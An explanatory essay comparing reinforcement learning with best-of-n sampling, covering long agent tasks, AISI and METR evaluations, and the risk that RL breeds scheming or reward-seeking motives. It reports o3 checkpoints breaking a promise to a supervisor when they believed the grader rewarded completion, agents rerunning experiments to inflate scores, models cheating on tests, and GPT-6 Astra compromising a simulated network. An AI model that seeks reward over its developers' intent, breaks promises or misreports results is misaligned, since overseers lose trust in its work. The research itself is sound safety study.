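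Even if RL only makes rare solutions common, the practical gain can be very large. If it raises the success rate from one in a thousand to nine in ten, one attempt is as likely to succeed as about 2,300 attempts by the base model. The gain is greater still when the checker makes mistakes. If the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers, training would raise the share of correct answers among those accepted from 2% to more than 99%. RL can also take much less compute than sampling, because each update builds on the previous ones. The solutions that RL makes rarer matter mainly to someone who can run hundreds of attempts and check them reliably.

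Most of these experiments used small open models and short training runs. The largest model was Yue and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter Qwen, and their own controlled runs lasted at most 450 steps. ProRL trained for much longer, but its model had only 1.5 billion parameters. Yue and colleagues leave open whether RL on a larger scale would eventually overtake the base model. We can't answer this question from the FrontierMath scores of successive GPT models, because the models' pre-training changed too.

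## Which long agent tasks are out of reach of repeated sampling?

A long task is out of reach of repeated sampling when an agent will almost certainly make a mistake it doesn't repair, and nobody can catch the mistake and go back before the end. Length makes this more likely, but not certain. In late 2026 two OpenAI models broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, although a typical run took one of them 15 hours and the other 43. Other agents had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time but failed to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found.

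### How small errors add up

Suppose a single error ruins a task and a developer can check only the finished work. As in the earlier ten-step example, the chance of success is the success rate per step raised to the power of the number of steps. The average number of attempts is one divided by that chance:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
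| 99% | 1.1 | 2.7 | 23,000 |
| 95% | 1.7 | 170 | 2 × 10^22 |
| 90% | 2.9 | 38,000 | 6 × 10^45 |

An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes 100 in a row 37% of the time, while one that gets 95% right does so only 0.6% of the time. On a test of single steps, the two would score only four percentage points apart.

Longer tasks also make each attempt more expensive. In a review of ways to measure agents, METR, a research group that tests AI systems, describes the expected cost of a success as the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of succeeding. If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each step right, going from 50 steps to 100 raises the average number of attempts needed for one success from 13 to 170. If each attempt also costs twice as much, the total cost rises about 26-fold.

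*More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures how many more tokens agents need to succeed as tasks get longer. For 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, it compares the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any successful agent used. The tokens rose as a power of the human time, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1, so a task ten times as long took about five to ten times as many tokens, though individual tasks varied a lot. AISI also gives round figures that rise faster than the fitted curve: thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week.

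An attempt that is too short can't succeed, however often the agent repeats it. No model AISI tested could complete The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens would have used over three times as many tokens and presumably all failed. Agents sometimes fail long tasks only because they run out of tokens. When AISI raised the limit on its hacking tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from roughly two hours to 14.

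An agent that repairs its own mistakes avoids much of the compounding of errors. Suppose it gets 95% of steps right on the first try, then notices and fixes four out of five of its errors. Only 1% of steps stay wrong, and the average number of attempts needed to complete a 100-step task falls from about 170 to fewer than three.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps. In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model, in which an agent has the same risk of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. Its success rate therefore halves each time the task's length increases by a fixed amount.

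Ord used METR's data on 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The best agent at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded half the time on tasks that took people 59 minutes, so its half-life was 59 minutes. Ord's model predicts that Claude would succeed 80% of the time on 19-minute tasks, which are about a third as long. METR had estimated 15 minutes. For 99% success, the tasks would have to take people less than a minute.

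Under this model, an agent with a half-life of one hour would need 256 attempts on average to complete an eight-hour task, and about a trillion to complete a 40-hour task. Ord took the rough fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better. Their success rate was about 50% at an hour and a half and still above 20% at 12 hours, whereas a constant half-life would have reduced it to 0.4% by then.

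In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a curve with one more parameter, k, which can be written as

success rate = 2^(−(t/T)^k),

where t is the length of the task and T is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If k = 1, the risk of failure per minute is constant. If k is smaller, the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, usually around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had a larger T but much the same k.

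There is a third possibility. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task as an opponent whose strength is its length, as in the rating systems for chess. In the simplest version, the agent's chance of success is T/(T + t). The three curves give very different numbers of attempts for an agent with T = 1 hour:

| Length of task | Constant risk | Falling risk (k = 0.6) | Task as opponent |
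|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 hours | 256 | 11 | 9 |
| 40 hours | 1 trillion | 570 | 41 |
| 160 hours | 10^48 | 2 million | 161 |

With the human value of k, a 40-hour task would take only 15 attempts. The evidence is now against a constant risk, but we can't tell from it what happens on tasks much longer than T. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve fits about as well as the one METR uses, which resembles the last column, but that the two give very different predictions for very short and very long tasks.

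Even the smaller numbers may be too optimistic, because they are based on success rates averaged over many tasks. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the risk appear to fall even if it is constant on each task, much as such a mixture produced the power laws for coverage. Ord had made the same point about people of differing ability. An agent that succeeds at one 40-hour attempt in 570 might solve one task in 570 every time and never solve the others, however many times it tried.

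More recent success rates also fall slowly as tasks get longer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the longer tasks take about twice as long, a constant risk of failure per hour would have given 21% for them. In March the figures were 23% and 13%, and a constant risk would have given 5% for the longer tasks. The slow decline could come from agents recovering from errors or from a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

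In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Greenblatt (2026) separates two reasons for the rising cost of running agents. The first is that longer tasks take more work, which an agent can still do for the same fraction of what a person would be paid. The second is that this fraction grows once tasks pass a certain length, which depends on the model. He expects that when work is easy to check, eight times the computation might double the length of task an agent can do, over a wide range of lengths. Beyond that range, returns could become so poor that the agent is at an exponential disadvantage to people, even on Lean proofs.

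Greenblatt's eightfold figure is a guess. In the last column of the table, doubling the length of a very long task doubles both the number of attempts and the cost of each, so the total cost rises about fourfold. His guess is therefore more pessimistic than the most favorable curve, but much less pessimistic than assuming a constant risk.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

A developer with a fixed number of tokens can use them all on one attempt or divide them among several. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches. The team, mostly from AISI, tested three generations each of Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT, released between May 2025 and March 2026.

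They used five benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (long software tasks), a 12-problem subset of FrontierMath, HealthBench (medical conversations), and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions). They also reanalyzed earlier results from ten models on 71 hacking challenges and from five models on The Last Ones.

The token limits were generous, from 5 million to 30 million per attempt on the five main benchmarks, and 50 million or 100 million on the hacking tasks. When an agent's record of its work grew too long, the model replaced the older parts with a summary. On the main benchmarks, the agent could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. In half of the attempts, the system told the agent after each submission whether the answer was right (or, on HealthBench, the answer's score). In the other half, the system confirmed only that it had saved the answer.

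Raising the budget from a typical published level to the full amount added about 12 percentage points on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, but only 1.3 on TerminalBench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro, where typical budgets were already large. Submitting more than one answer helped on every benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25 points when the agent received feedback on whether its answers were correct, and 9 without it. Feedback made less difference on the other benchmarks, and on three of the five it had no significant effect on eventual success.

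The team also separated three kinds of progress. A task was within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two independent attempts. Reliability was the share of attempts that succeeded on those tasks, and efficiency was the number of tokens a successful attempt used. The team left out The Last Ones, which is a single task. On the other six benchmarks, newer models always had more tasks within reach. They were more reliable on all except HealthBench, but used significantly fewer tokens on only four.

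A task beyond a model's reach in this sense may still be within reach of repeated sampling, as in the studies of RL and base models. For example, a model with a 5% chance of solving a task has only a 2% chance of solving it at least twice in five attempts.

To compare long and short attempts, McFadyen and colleagues used the same runs and asked what would have happened if they had split the full budget into ten equal parts. They counted a task as solved if any of the ten short attempts succeeded:

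| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total tokens before ten attempts did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million |

Splitting the budget across several attempts helped most on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, where the model only has to write an answer. On the other three benchmarks, the model works in an environment where the files it changes and the programs it runs affect what it can do next. On these, ten short attempts beat one long one only when the total budget was close to the limit, because each attempt needed millions of tokens to make any progress.

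On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long attempt, although 12 problems are too few to support a firm conclusion. The comparison also favors short attempts because it leaves out the need to identify which of the ten succeeded.

These results don't show that sampling fails on tasks that keep state. Each attempt started from a fresh copy of the environment, so nothing carried over from earlier failures, and each short attempt had only a tenth of the budget. Ten full-length attempts would solve more tasks than one, but would use about ten times the budget.

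### A two-week programming contest

When a task has a graded score, Elo ratings can show whether an agent is doing more than repeated sampling. Suppose one entrant makes 20 independent attempts and another makes ten, all equally good on average. The best of the 30 attempts is equally likely to be any of them, so the first entrant wins two times out of three. On the Elo scale, used in chess, that is a lead of 120 points. Repeated sampling gains 120 points each time the number of attempts doubles, so its rating rises in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of attempts. An agent that learns from its earlier attempts should gain more than 120 points per doubling.

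AtCoder Heuristic Contest 014, a two-week programming contest held in 2022, allows such a comparison. Contestants wrote programs that place rectangles on a grid of dots, and they could see their scores and submit improvements throughout. Nobody knows the highest possible score. In a recreation of the contest, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each had five separate 24-hour runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

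Both agents improved quickly during the first few hours, but by the end of the 24 hours they were gaining less than the repeated-sampling line predicts. The top human contestants started more slowly but kept improving for days. Over that longer period, they improved faster than the line predicts and passed the agents by a large margin.

This is a single contest, with only five runs per agent. The human groups were the top 10 and top 50 finishers. Contestants who stopped improving were less likely to finish that high, so the late improvement looks more typical of people than it is. People also had two weeks to compete, compared with one day for the agents.

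An agent that falls below the line would have made better use of the last few hours by starting fresh attempts than by continuing. METR researchers report a similar result in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* for RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks. A single attempt usually levels off, but the best score among many independent attempts kept rising, even though the researchers had expected it to level off too. Picking the best attempt is easy on RE-Bench because agents can typically see their scores as they work.

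On AISI's benchmarks, by contrast, newer models often benefited from continuing one long attempt. Differences in scoring may explain part of the contrast. A short attempt at an optimization problem usually gets some score, and a lucky one may get a high score, whereas a half-finished software task usually gets nothing. Fresh starts therefore help more when every attempt produces a usable result.

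### Attempts at original research

Research tasks are long, and it's often hard to tell whether an idea has worked. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether agents could invent a method for training language models. The target was the improvement from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen this method. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access.

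GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% without adjusting for its slower training. The method seems to have been recalled from earlier work. Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both agents also used a bad form of best-of-n. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the highest scores, which made useless changes look helpful. More runs make this worse, because the best score keeps rising even though the method hasn't improved. A developer who samples many research projects and keeps the one with the highest reported score will tend to pick one whose score was inflated by luck in the same way.

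The models struggled with more than coming up with new ideas. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the paper in training but still didn't match its result. Prime Intellect's own autonomous research experiments with several recent models also produced no fundamentally new method, though some models chose and carried out experiments much better than others.

In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent based on GPT-5 made three attempts at each of five research tasks, with up to 24 hours per attempt. It beat the starting method in only one of the 15 attempts, but in that one it also beat the human researchers' solution. The original evaluation programs could detect this success, so repeated sampling looks useful for that task. It is unclear whether it would help with the other four, because three failures in a row are compatible with any chance of success per attempt from zero to about 63%.

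Trying again helps less if every attempt fails for the same reason. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which two agents each had six days to answer the main question of an unpublished AI paper. The original authors rejected both results. The agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed direction, even when they found in their own reviews the problems that the experts later raised. Both stopped with more than half of their API budget unspent.

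Two runs are too few to show how often an agent would recover from a bad start. But if agents rarely change course, many runs may repeat the same mistake. Checking the results would also take a lot of work, because an expert would have to read each paper.

### A network that no longer resists

The strongest recent result on a long task comes from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network. An agent has to obtain an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, from the research part of the network. AISI did not plant a route to the hash. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

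According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. With 12 successes in 12 attempts, we can be 95% confident that the success rate is above 78%. If the attack had 100 steps that all had to go right, a success rate that high would require an unrecoverable failure rate below 0.25% per step.

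The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. A setup error let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections, and no person or AI was responding to the intrusion.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures don't prove that it couldn't complete the task with more attempts. Even 12 failures in a row would show only that its chance of success was below about 22% per attempt. Success would be easy to check, since the hash is either right or wrong, and AISI could reset the simulation after each run. The limit would be cost, because a thousand attempts at GPT-6 Astra's price per run would come to about $430,000.

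In a real network, failed attempts leave traces and can alert the defenders, so an attacker who needs hundreds of tries is much more likely to be caught than one who needs two. An official of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, cautioned that the results give no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

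### What puts a task out of reach

The most basic obstacle is a low success rate per step. If a developer can run 1,000 attempts and wants a 90% chance that at least one succeeds, each attempt needs at least a 0.23% chance of success. Each step must then succeed about 94% of the time in a 100-step task, and about 99.4% of the time in a 1,000-step task. Errors that the agent later repairs don't count as failures.

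A task that is within these limits can still be too expensive if nobody can check it before the end, or if the agent can't return to an earlier point. Take the 100-step task with 95% success per step. These are the average numbers of steps the agent takes before it succeeds:

| What the developer can do | Steps taken |
|---|---|
| Check only the finished work | 17,000 |
| Notice an error immediately, but then start again | 3,400 |
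| Notice an error immediately and retry only that step | 105 |

Early checks reduce the compute needed by a factor of five, and being able to return to an earlier state reduces it by another factor of 32. In software work, a developer can often save a copy of the whole machine and restore it. That isn't possible in a negotiation, or in a laboratory experiment that uses up its materials.

Repeated sampling is especially risky when actions are irreversible, because a failed attempt can do lasting harm. Suppose 0.6% of attempts at a task succeed and another 1% do serious damage, such as deleting a customer's data. An agent that keeps trying until it succeeds will do damage first about 63% of the time. Repeated sampling can avoid this only if the agent practices on a copy realistic enough for the successful attempt to work on the original.

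The last obstacle is a missing skill. If an agent rarely notices that its plan has failed, or rarely goes back to try another, its attempts tend to fail in the same way. Sampling can select the rare attempt in which the agent recovers, but a long task may require it to recover dozens of times in a single attempt.

Success on TravelPlanner, a test of planning trips, can be rare before specialized training. An agent has to search for flights, hotels and restaurants, then write a sensible itinerary that fits the traveler's budget and preferences. In Wu, Sun and colleagues' *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained to follow instructions succeeded on 0.1% of 1,000 test requests. Fine-tuning on 1,198 successful examples from a stronger model raised this to 19.7%, and RL raised it to 62.8%.

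If all requests were equally hard and a perfect checker were available, the original model would need about 990 attempts per request to match the RL-trained model's single attempt, and the fine-tuned model would need five. Most of the reduction therefore came from the fine-tuning examples, which averaged nine tool calls each. The original model may have failed largely because it didn't know the format of the task, since the fine-tuning was mainly meant to teach it to follow the rules for using the tools.

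Fine-tuning on the examples also made it easier to get a first reward in RL. Wu and colleagues sampled attempts in groups of eight. With the original model, fewer than 1% of these groups would have contained a fully successful plan, compared with about 83% after fine-tuning. Their RL could also give partial credit to plans that met only some of the requirements.

There is little direct evidence about tasks longer than TravelPlanner's, which are short compared with a week of software work. Nearly every agent in the tests above had already been through RL, including GPT-5.6 Sol and both versions of Astra. Their failures suggest that a base model would fail too, but we can't infer from their successes how often it would succeed. The earlier search-agent experiment did compare a model before and after RL, but on questions that needed only a few searches. A direct test on long tasks would give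 a base model the same tools and many full-length attempts. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price on Zero Energy, 1,000 attempts at a single task would cost $168,000.

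## Could developers give up reinforcement learning and rely on sampling?

Developers could give up RL where the base model already succeeds fairly often and a dependable checker can pick out the successes. Elsewhere they would lose a lot of ability. In return they would get a guarantee that RL lacks, which is that best-of-n makes any kind of output at most n times as likely as it is from the base model. The value of that guarantee depends on how likely RL is to produce bad motives, and researchers disagree about that.

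### One limit for good and bad outputs

Suppose the base model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a program that passes every test but contains a hidden back door for later use. Best-of-1,000 delivers such a program at most one time in 1,000, however highly the scorer ranks it. This bound holds whatever the outputs contain, so it limits ability as well as harm. If the base model writes a brilliant solution one time in a million, best-of-1,000 also delivers that solution at most one time in 1,000.

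Only the scorer can treat the two programs differently. When scores don't tie, best-of-n makes an output at percentile u of the base model's scores n·u^(n−1) times as likely. For an output with a base rate of one in a million, best-of-1,000 gives:

| Scorer's ranking of the output | Change in its probability | New frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Very top | 1,000 times as likely | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99.5th percentile | 7 times as likely | 1 in 150,000 |
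| 99th percentile | 23 times less likely | 1 in 23 million |
| 95th percentile | Almost eliminated | Practically never |

Even a slightly lower score therefore eliminates the back-door program. But a scheming model's outputs are meant to look good, so they may be among those the scorer ranks highest.

A developer who keeps sampling until the tests pass no longer has even the limit set by n. If the base model solves a hard problem honestly one time in a million and passes the tests by cheating one time in 100,000, the search takes about 90,000 attempts on average, and about 10 of every 11 programs that pass are cheats.

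### Where the protection runs out

The bound is a multiple of the base model's rate of scheming, so it is useful only if that rate is tiny. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million samples without any cases of scheming, and someone would have to be able to recognize a case. In the Kimi K2.6 experiment described earlier, the model had the troublesome traits before RL began.

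A model with a low average rate of scheming can also scheme every time in certain situations. If it schemes whenever a request suggests that nobody is watching, all n samples for that request are bad, and even a perfect scorer has nothing better to choose. Best-of-n doesn't make such requests more common, however.

Repeated selection weakens the guarantee further. Suppose a harmful plan takes five unusual choices in a row, each with a 1% chance, so the base model follows it one time in ten billion. If a stepwise search picks the best of ten candidates for each choice, and the harmful ones score highest, the chance rises to about one in 125,000. With 100 candidates per choice, it is about one in ten. Training the model on the selected outputs has a similar effect, because T rounds of best-of-n can make an output n^T times as likely.

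The risk also grows with the number of users. A service that answers ten million requests a day with a base rate of one scheming output in a million would deliver about ten a day from single samples, and up to 10,000 with best-of-1,000. If one such output could do irreparable harm, the developer would want less than, say, a 1% chance of even one in a billion requests. Best-of-1,000 could guarantee that only if the base rate were below one in 100 trillion, which nobody could verify by testing.

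### A difference in kind or only in amount?

RL has no comparable cap, but it might still be the same kind of optimization, applied more strongly. Commenters under Buck Shlegeris's 2022 post on RLHF argued about this at length. Dalrymple worried that RL can break the link between seeming right and being right. Shlegeris replied that RL with a KL penalty ends up reweighting the base model's outputs, much as filtering does.

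Erik Jenner illustrated Dalrymple's side with two correlated quantities, here called approval and truth. If their correlation is 0.5, picking the most approved of 1,000 answers raises approval by about 3.2 standard deviations and truth by about 1.6. A change to the weights could raise approval by just as much without changing truth.

A KL penalty discourages raising approval without truth, though. If both quantities are normally distributed, raising approval alone moves the model 7.0 nats, while the same rise in approval moves it only 5.3 nats if truth rises too, as the correlation predicts. A model trained with the penalty would therefore tend to preserve the correlation, provided that training finds the ideal solution.

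Sam Marks described a case where best-of-n sampling makes answers more truthful but RL does the opposite. A model mixes the output of three internal modules, with weights that add up to one. The first module is meant to produce output that is both true and persuasive, the second only true, and the third only persuasive. The scorer measures only persuasiveness. Best-of-n sampling favors answers in which the first module happened to do well, so truthfulness rises along with persuasiveness. RL instead changes the mixing weights. If the third module is the most persuasive, it ends up with all the weight, and truthfulness falls to zero.

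Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, answered that Marks's model lacks the capacity to produce the filtered distribution. He thought that only such a limit could cause the mismatch when there is a KL penalty, and that without the penalty the result would depend on the details of gradient descent. Marks agreed that the limit mattered, but doubted that a real network could come very close to the ideal distribution. He also noted that filtering would be uncompetitive in the example, because the number of samples needed to match the RL-trained model grows exponentially with the square of that model's persuasiveness.

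Lawrence Chan, who mostly defended the equivalence, gave an example where it fails. A model can write a million ordinary sentences, with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence to which a faulty scorer gives 100,000. If the developer keeps only sentences that score above 99, about 1 in 10,000 of them is the adversarial one. RL with a KL penalty multiplies each sentence's probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. To keep the adversarial sentence down to about 2% of outputs, β has to be 10,000, which raises the probability of the best ordinary sentence relative to the worst by only 1%. With β at 5,000, the model writes the adversarial sentence 99.8% of the time.

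Clipping the rewards at 100 would solve this. In general, if the highest and lowest rewards differ by R, the ideal solution makes no output more than e^(R/β) times as likely, so RL with a KL penalty also has a cap. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the cap is about 22,000. But the cap applies only to the ideal solution. Dalrymple expected gradient descent to collapse onto a few outputs before the penalty had much effect, and Chan proposed making the penalty stronger in response.

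Chan also observed that RL regularly finds outputs 30 nats or more from the base model, while nobody will ever draw the roughly e^30 (ten trillion) samples needed to get that far with best-of-n. Sampling that heavily would not be clearly safe either. Shlegeris concluded only that nobody can say which method does more damage at a given reward without knowing how the score relates to the true value.

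The equivalence covers only outputs for the same prompt. This gap matters more for scheming, because motives show up on new prompts, and only training carries anything over to those. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 20% of attempts, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. Filtering for success multiplies the odds of such attempts by at most 1.2, which raises their share to at most 23%, however large n is. But if RL carries the habit over to new problems, where it has the same advantage, each batch of problems can multiply the odds by 1.2 again, because the weights retain the earlier increases. The share then reaches 61% after ten batches and 91% after 20.

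### What RL selects for

The calculation is a simple case of the Price equation, which biologists use to track how selection spreads a trait. In the equation's basic form, the change in a trait's average equals the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. Here, reward takes the place of reproductive success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to GRPO. In a toy experiment, reward depended on an action's quality and not on a separate trait. The trait still became more common when it was positively correlated with quality, and rarer when the correlation was negative. If no available action showed the trait, RL couldn't change it.

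So RL, like sampling, needs some existing behavior to amplify, which supports the view that the two differ in degree. But a low starting rate protects much less against RL than against sampling. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reasoning about reward can take over even if it is very rare at first, provided training covers enough different environments. The toy model assumes that such reasoning helps on average and transfers between environments at least as well as ordinary skills do. *Physics of RL* calls several of the toy model's assumptions unrealistic and proposes testing them on small models.

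Some of that work has begun. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition. This method measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team tested it on several RL pipelines.

Redwood Research, a safety research group, has a broader theory called the behavioral selection model, which holds that a motive spreads if the behavior it causes gets reinforced. The group's *Fitness-Seekers* lists three kinds of motive that would do about equally well in training. Fitness-seekers want reward, or something close to it, such as influence over how the deployed model behaves. Schemers want that influence as a means to some other goal. The third kind is a patchwork of narrower drives that together earn a high reward.

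Because all of these earn about the same reward, other factors decide which one emerges. Fitness-seekers and schemers are simple in one respect, since a single goal covers every situation. But a schemer also has to keep checking whether seeking reward still serves its real goal. During training it always does, so the extra reasoning doesn't change what the schemer does and might gradually disappear, which favors fitness-seekers over schemers.

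The theory also suggests that if developers notice signs of reward-seeking in a model and train against them, they may get a model that hides its motives better. Filtering has a milder version of this problem. A scorer that rejects visible misbehavior will sometimes select outputs with hidden misbehavior, but filtering can't train the model to hide it.

### A promise to a supervisor

The most direct evidence that RL can produce such motives comes from OpenAI's o3. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested copies of the model saved at different points in an RL run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. A model trying to please its grader behaves the same as one trying to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. To tell the two apart, the team changed what the models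 believed about the grader.

They fine-tuned two copies of the same checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Then they gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

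| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The team found a similar trend with harmless questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as RL went on. The results changed much less when the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and an invented European law.

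This is good evidence that RL made one model more sensitive to its grader's wishes. It is weaker evidence about the base model, because the early checkpoint had already been through some RL. The strength of the trend also varied between tasks, and the test can't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from a scheming model, which pursues reward as a means to something else.

The kind of RL matters too. Højmark and colleagues found that a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on its tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

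### Reasons to worry less

In Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Scott Alexander describes an experiment by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a version of Claude on the worst RL environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The resulting model cheated freely on graded tasks, but its bad behavior was mostly confined to situations that resembled its training. Like an ordinary Claude, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, unless the researchers told it that it was being graded and made the grader visible.

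RL can also spread good behavior. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, OpenAI mixed a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness into its usual RL. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests of honesty, reward hacking and similar matters, and harmful fine-tuning had less effect on it afterwards. A developer who gave up RL would also lose this tool.

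*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* gives a more general argument. A few megabytes of a reasoning model's transcripts are enough to teach a base model to reason the same way, so RL can't have added much information to what the model learned from terabytes of text. That text contains few characters who work hard at math problems while secretly plotting. Nearly all of RL goes into learning which problem-solving methods work, and models don't know enough about their graders for plotting to help them. The author had put the chance of scheming at about 25% for the first AIs that could speed up alignment research tenfold, and such considerations lowered that estimate to about 15%.

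A few megabytes is still more than enough to encode a new goal, so the argument depends heavily on models not knowing how they are graded. A commenter objected that a late o3 checkpoint had tried at great length to guess what its reward looked like, and the author replied that the examples came from environments whose prompts pointed towards scheming. More recent evidence weakens that reply. Højmark and colleagues report that early snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about graders without special prompting. A monitor of the model's internal activity also found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Thinking about graders falls short of scheming, but the argument assumed that models would lack this awareness.

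### Paying for every answer

If RL carries some risk, a developer has to weigh it against the price of doing without. Best-of-n costs n times as much as a single sample every time someone asks a question, plus the cost of scoring. RL costs a lot once for each new model. If a training run costs R dollars and a single answer costs c, RL becomes cheaper after

R / ((n − 1)c)

requests. Suppose that RL costs $10 million, that an answer costs one cent, and that best-of-n gives equally good results:

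| Samples per answer | Cost per answer | Requests before RL is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $0.04 | 333 million |
| 64 | $0.64 | 16 million |
| 1,000 | $10 | 1 million |
| 60,000 | $600 | 17,000 |

A service with 100 million requests a day would reach the 16 million in the second row within four hours. The table somewhat overstates sampling's disadvantage, because RL-trained models often write longer answers, about twice as long in the Qwen experiment on AIME problems. Users also don't have to wait n times as long, since the samples can run in parallel. Even with such allowances, best-of-60,000 is impractical for everyday use, and many long agent tasks would need more than 60,000 samples.

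A developer who gave up reinforcement learning (RL) for sampling would have to compete with others who kept using it. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, confirmed that the company's latest RL run used more computing power than any before it.

OpenAI still uses RL but monitors it for problems. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking signs of misalignment from step to step during RL, which helps the company decide whether to continue a run or modify it. OpenAI has also brought in outside evaluators, including Apollo Research, whose task includes checking whether training gave the models an incentive to work secretly against their developers. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained in December that OpenAI was limiting the evaluation to one part of a model's training.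 Chen replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial offer and that Apollo could ask for more access.

### Middle courses

Developers can compromise by doing a little RL and then sampling with a moderate n. Suppose the base model solves a problem one time in a million. If RL raises that to one time in 100, then 459 samples give a 99% chance of success with a perfect checker. RL still has to cover 9.2 of the 13.8 nats between the base model and certain success. If it stops earlier, each further 2.3 nats left to sampling multiplies the number of samples needed by ten.

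The o3 results give this compromise some support, because the early checkpoint was far less sensitive to its grader than the late one. They don't show how much ability OpenAI would have lost by stopping training at that checkpoint. WebGPT's main models used no RL, but Nakano and colleagues left it out because it added little, not because they feared scheming.

Some researchers would put off heavy RL until models that learned mostly by imitation can help with safety research. That works only if imitation makes models capable enough to help. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing AI, first learned from human games but still needed an enormous amount of RL to approach the level of the best professionals.

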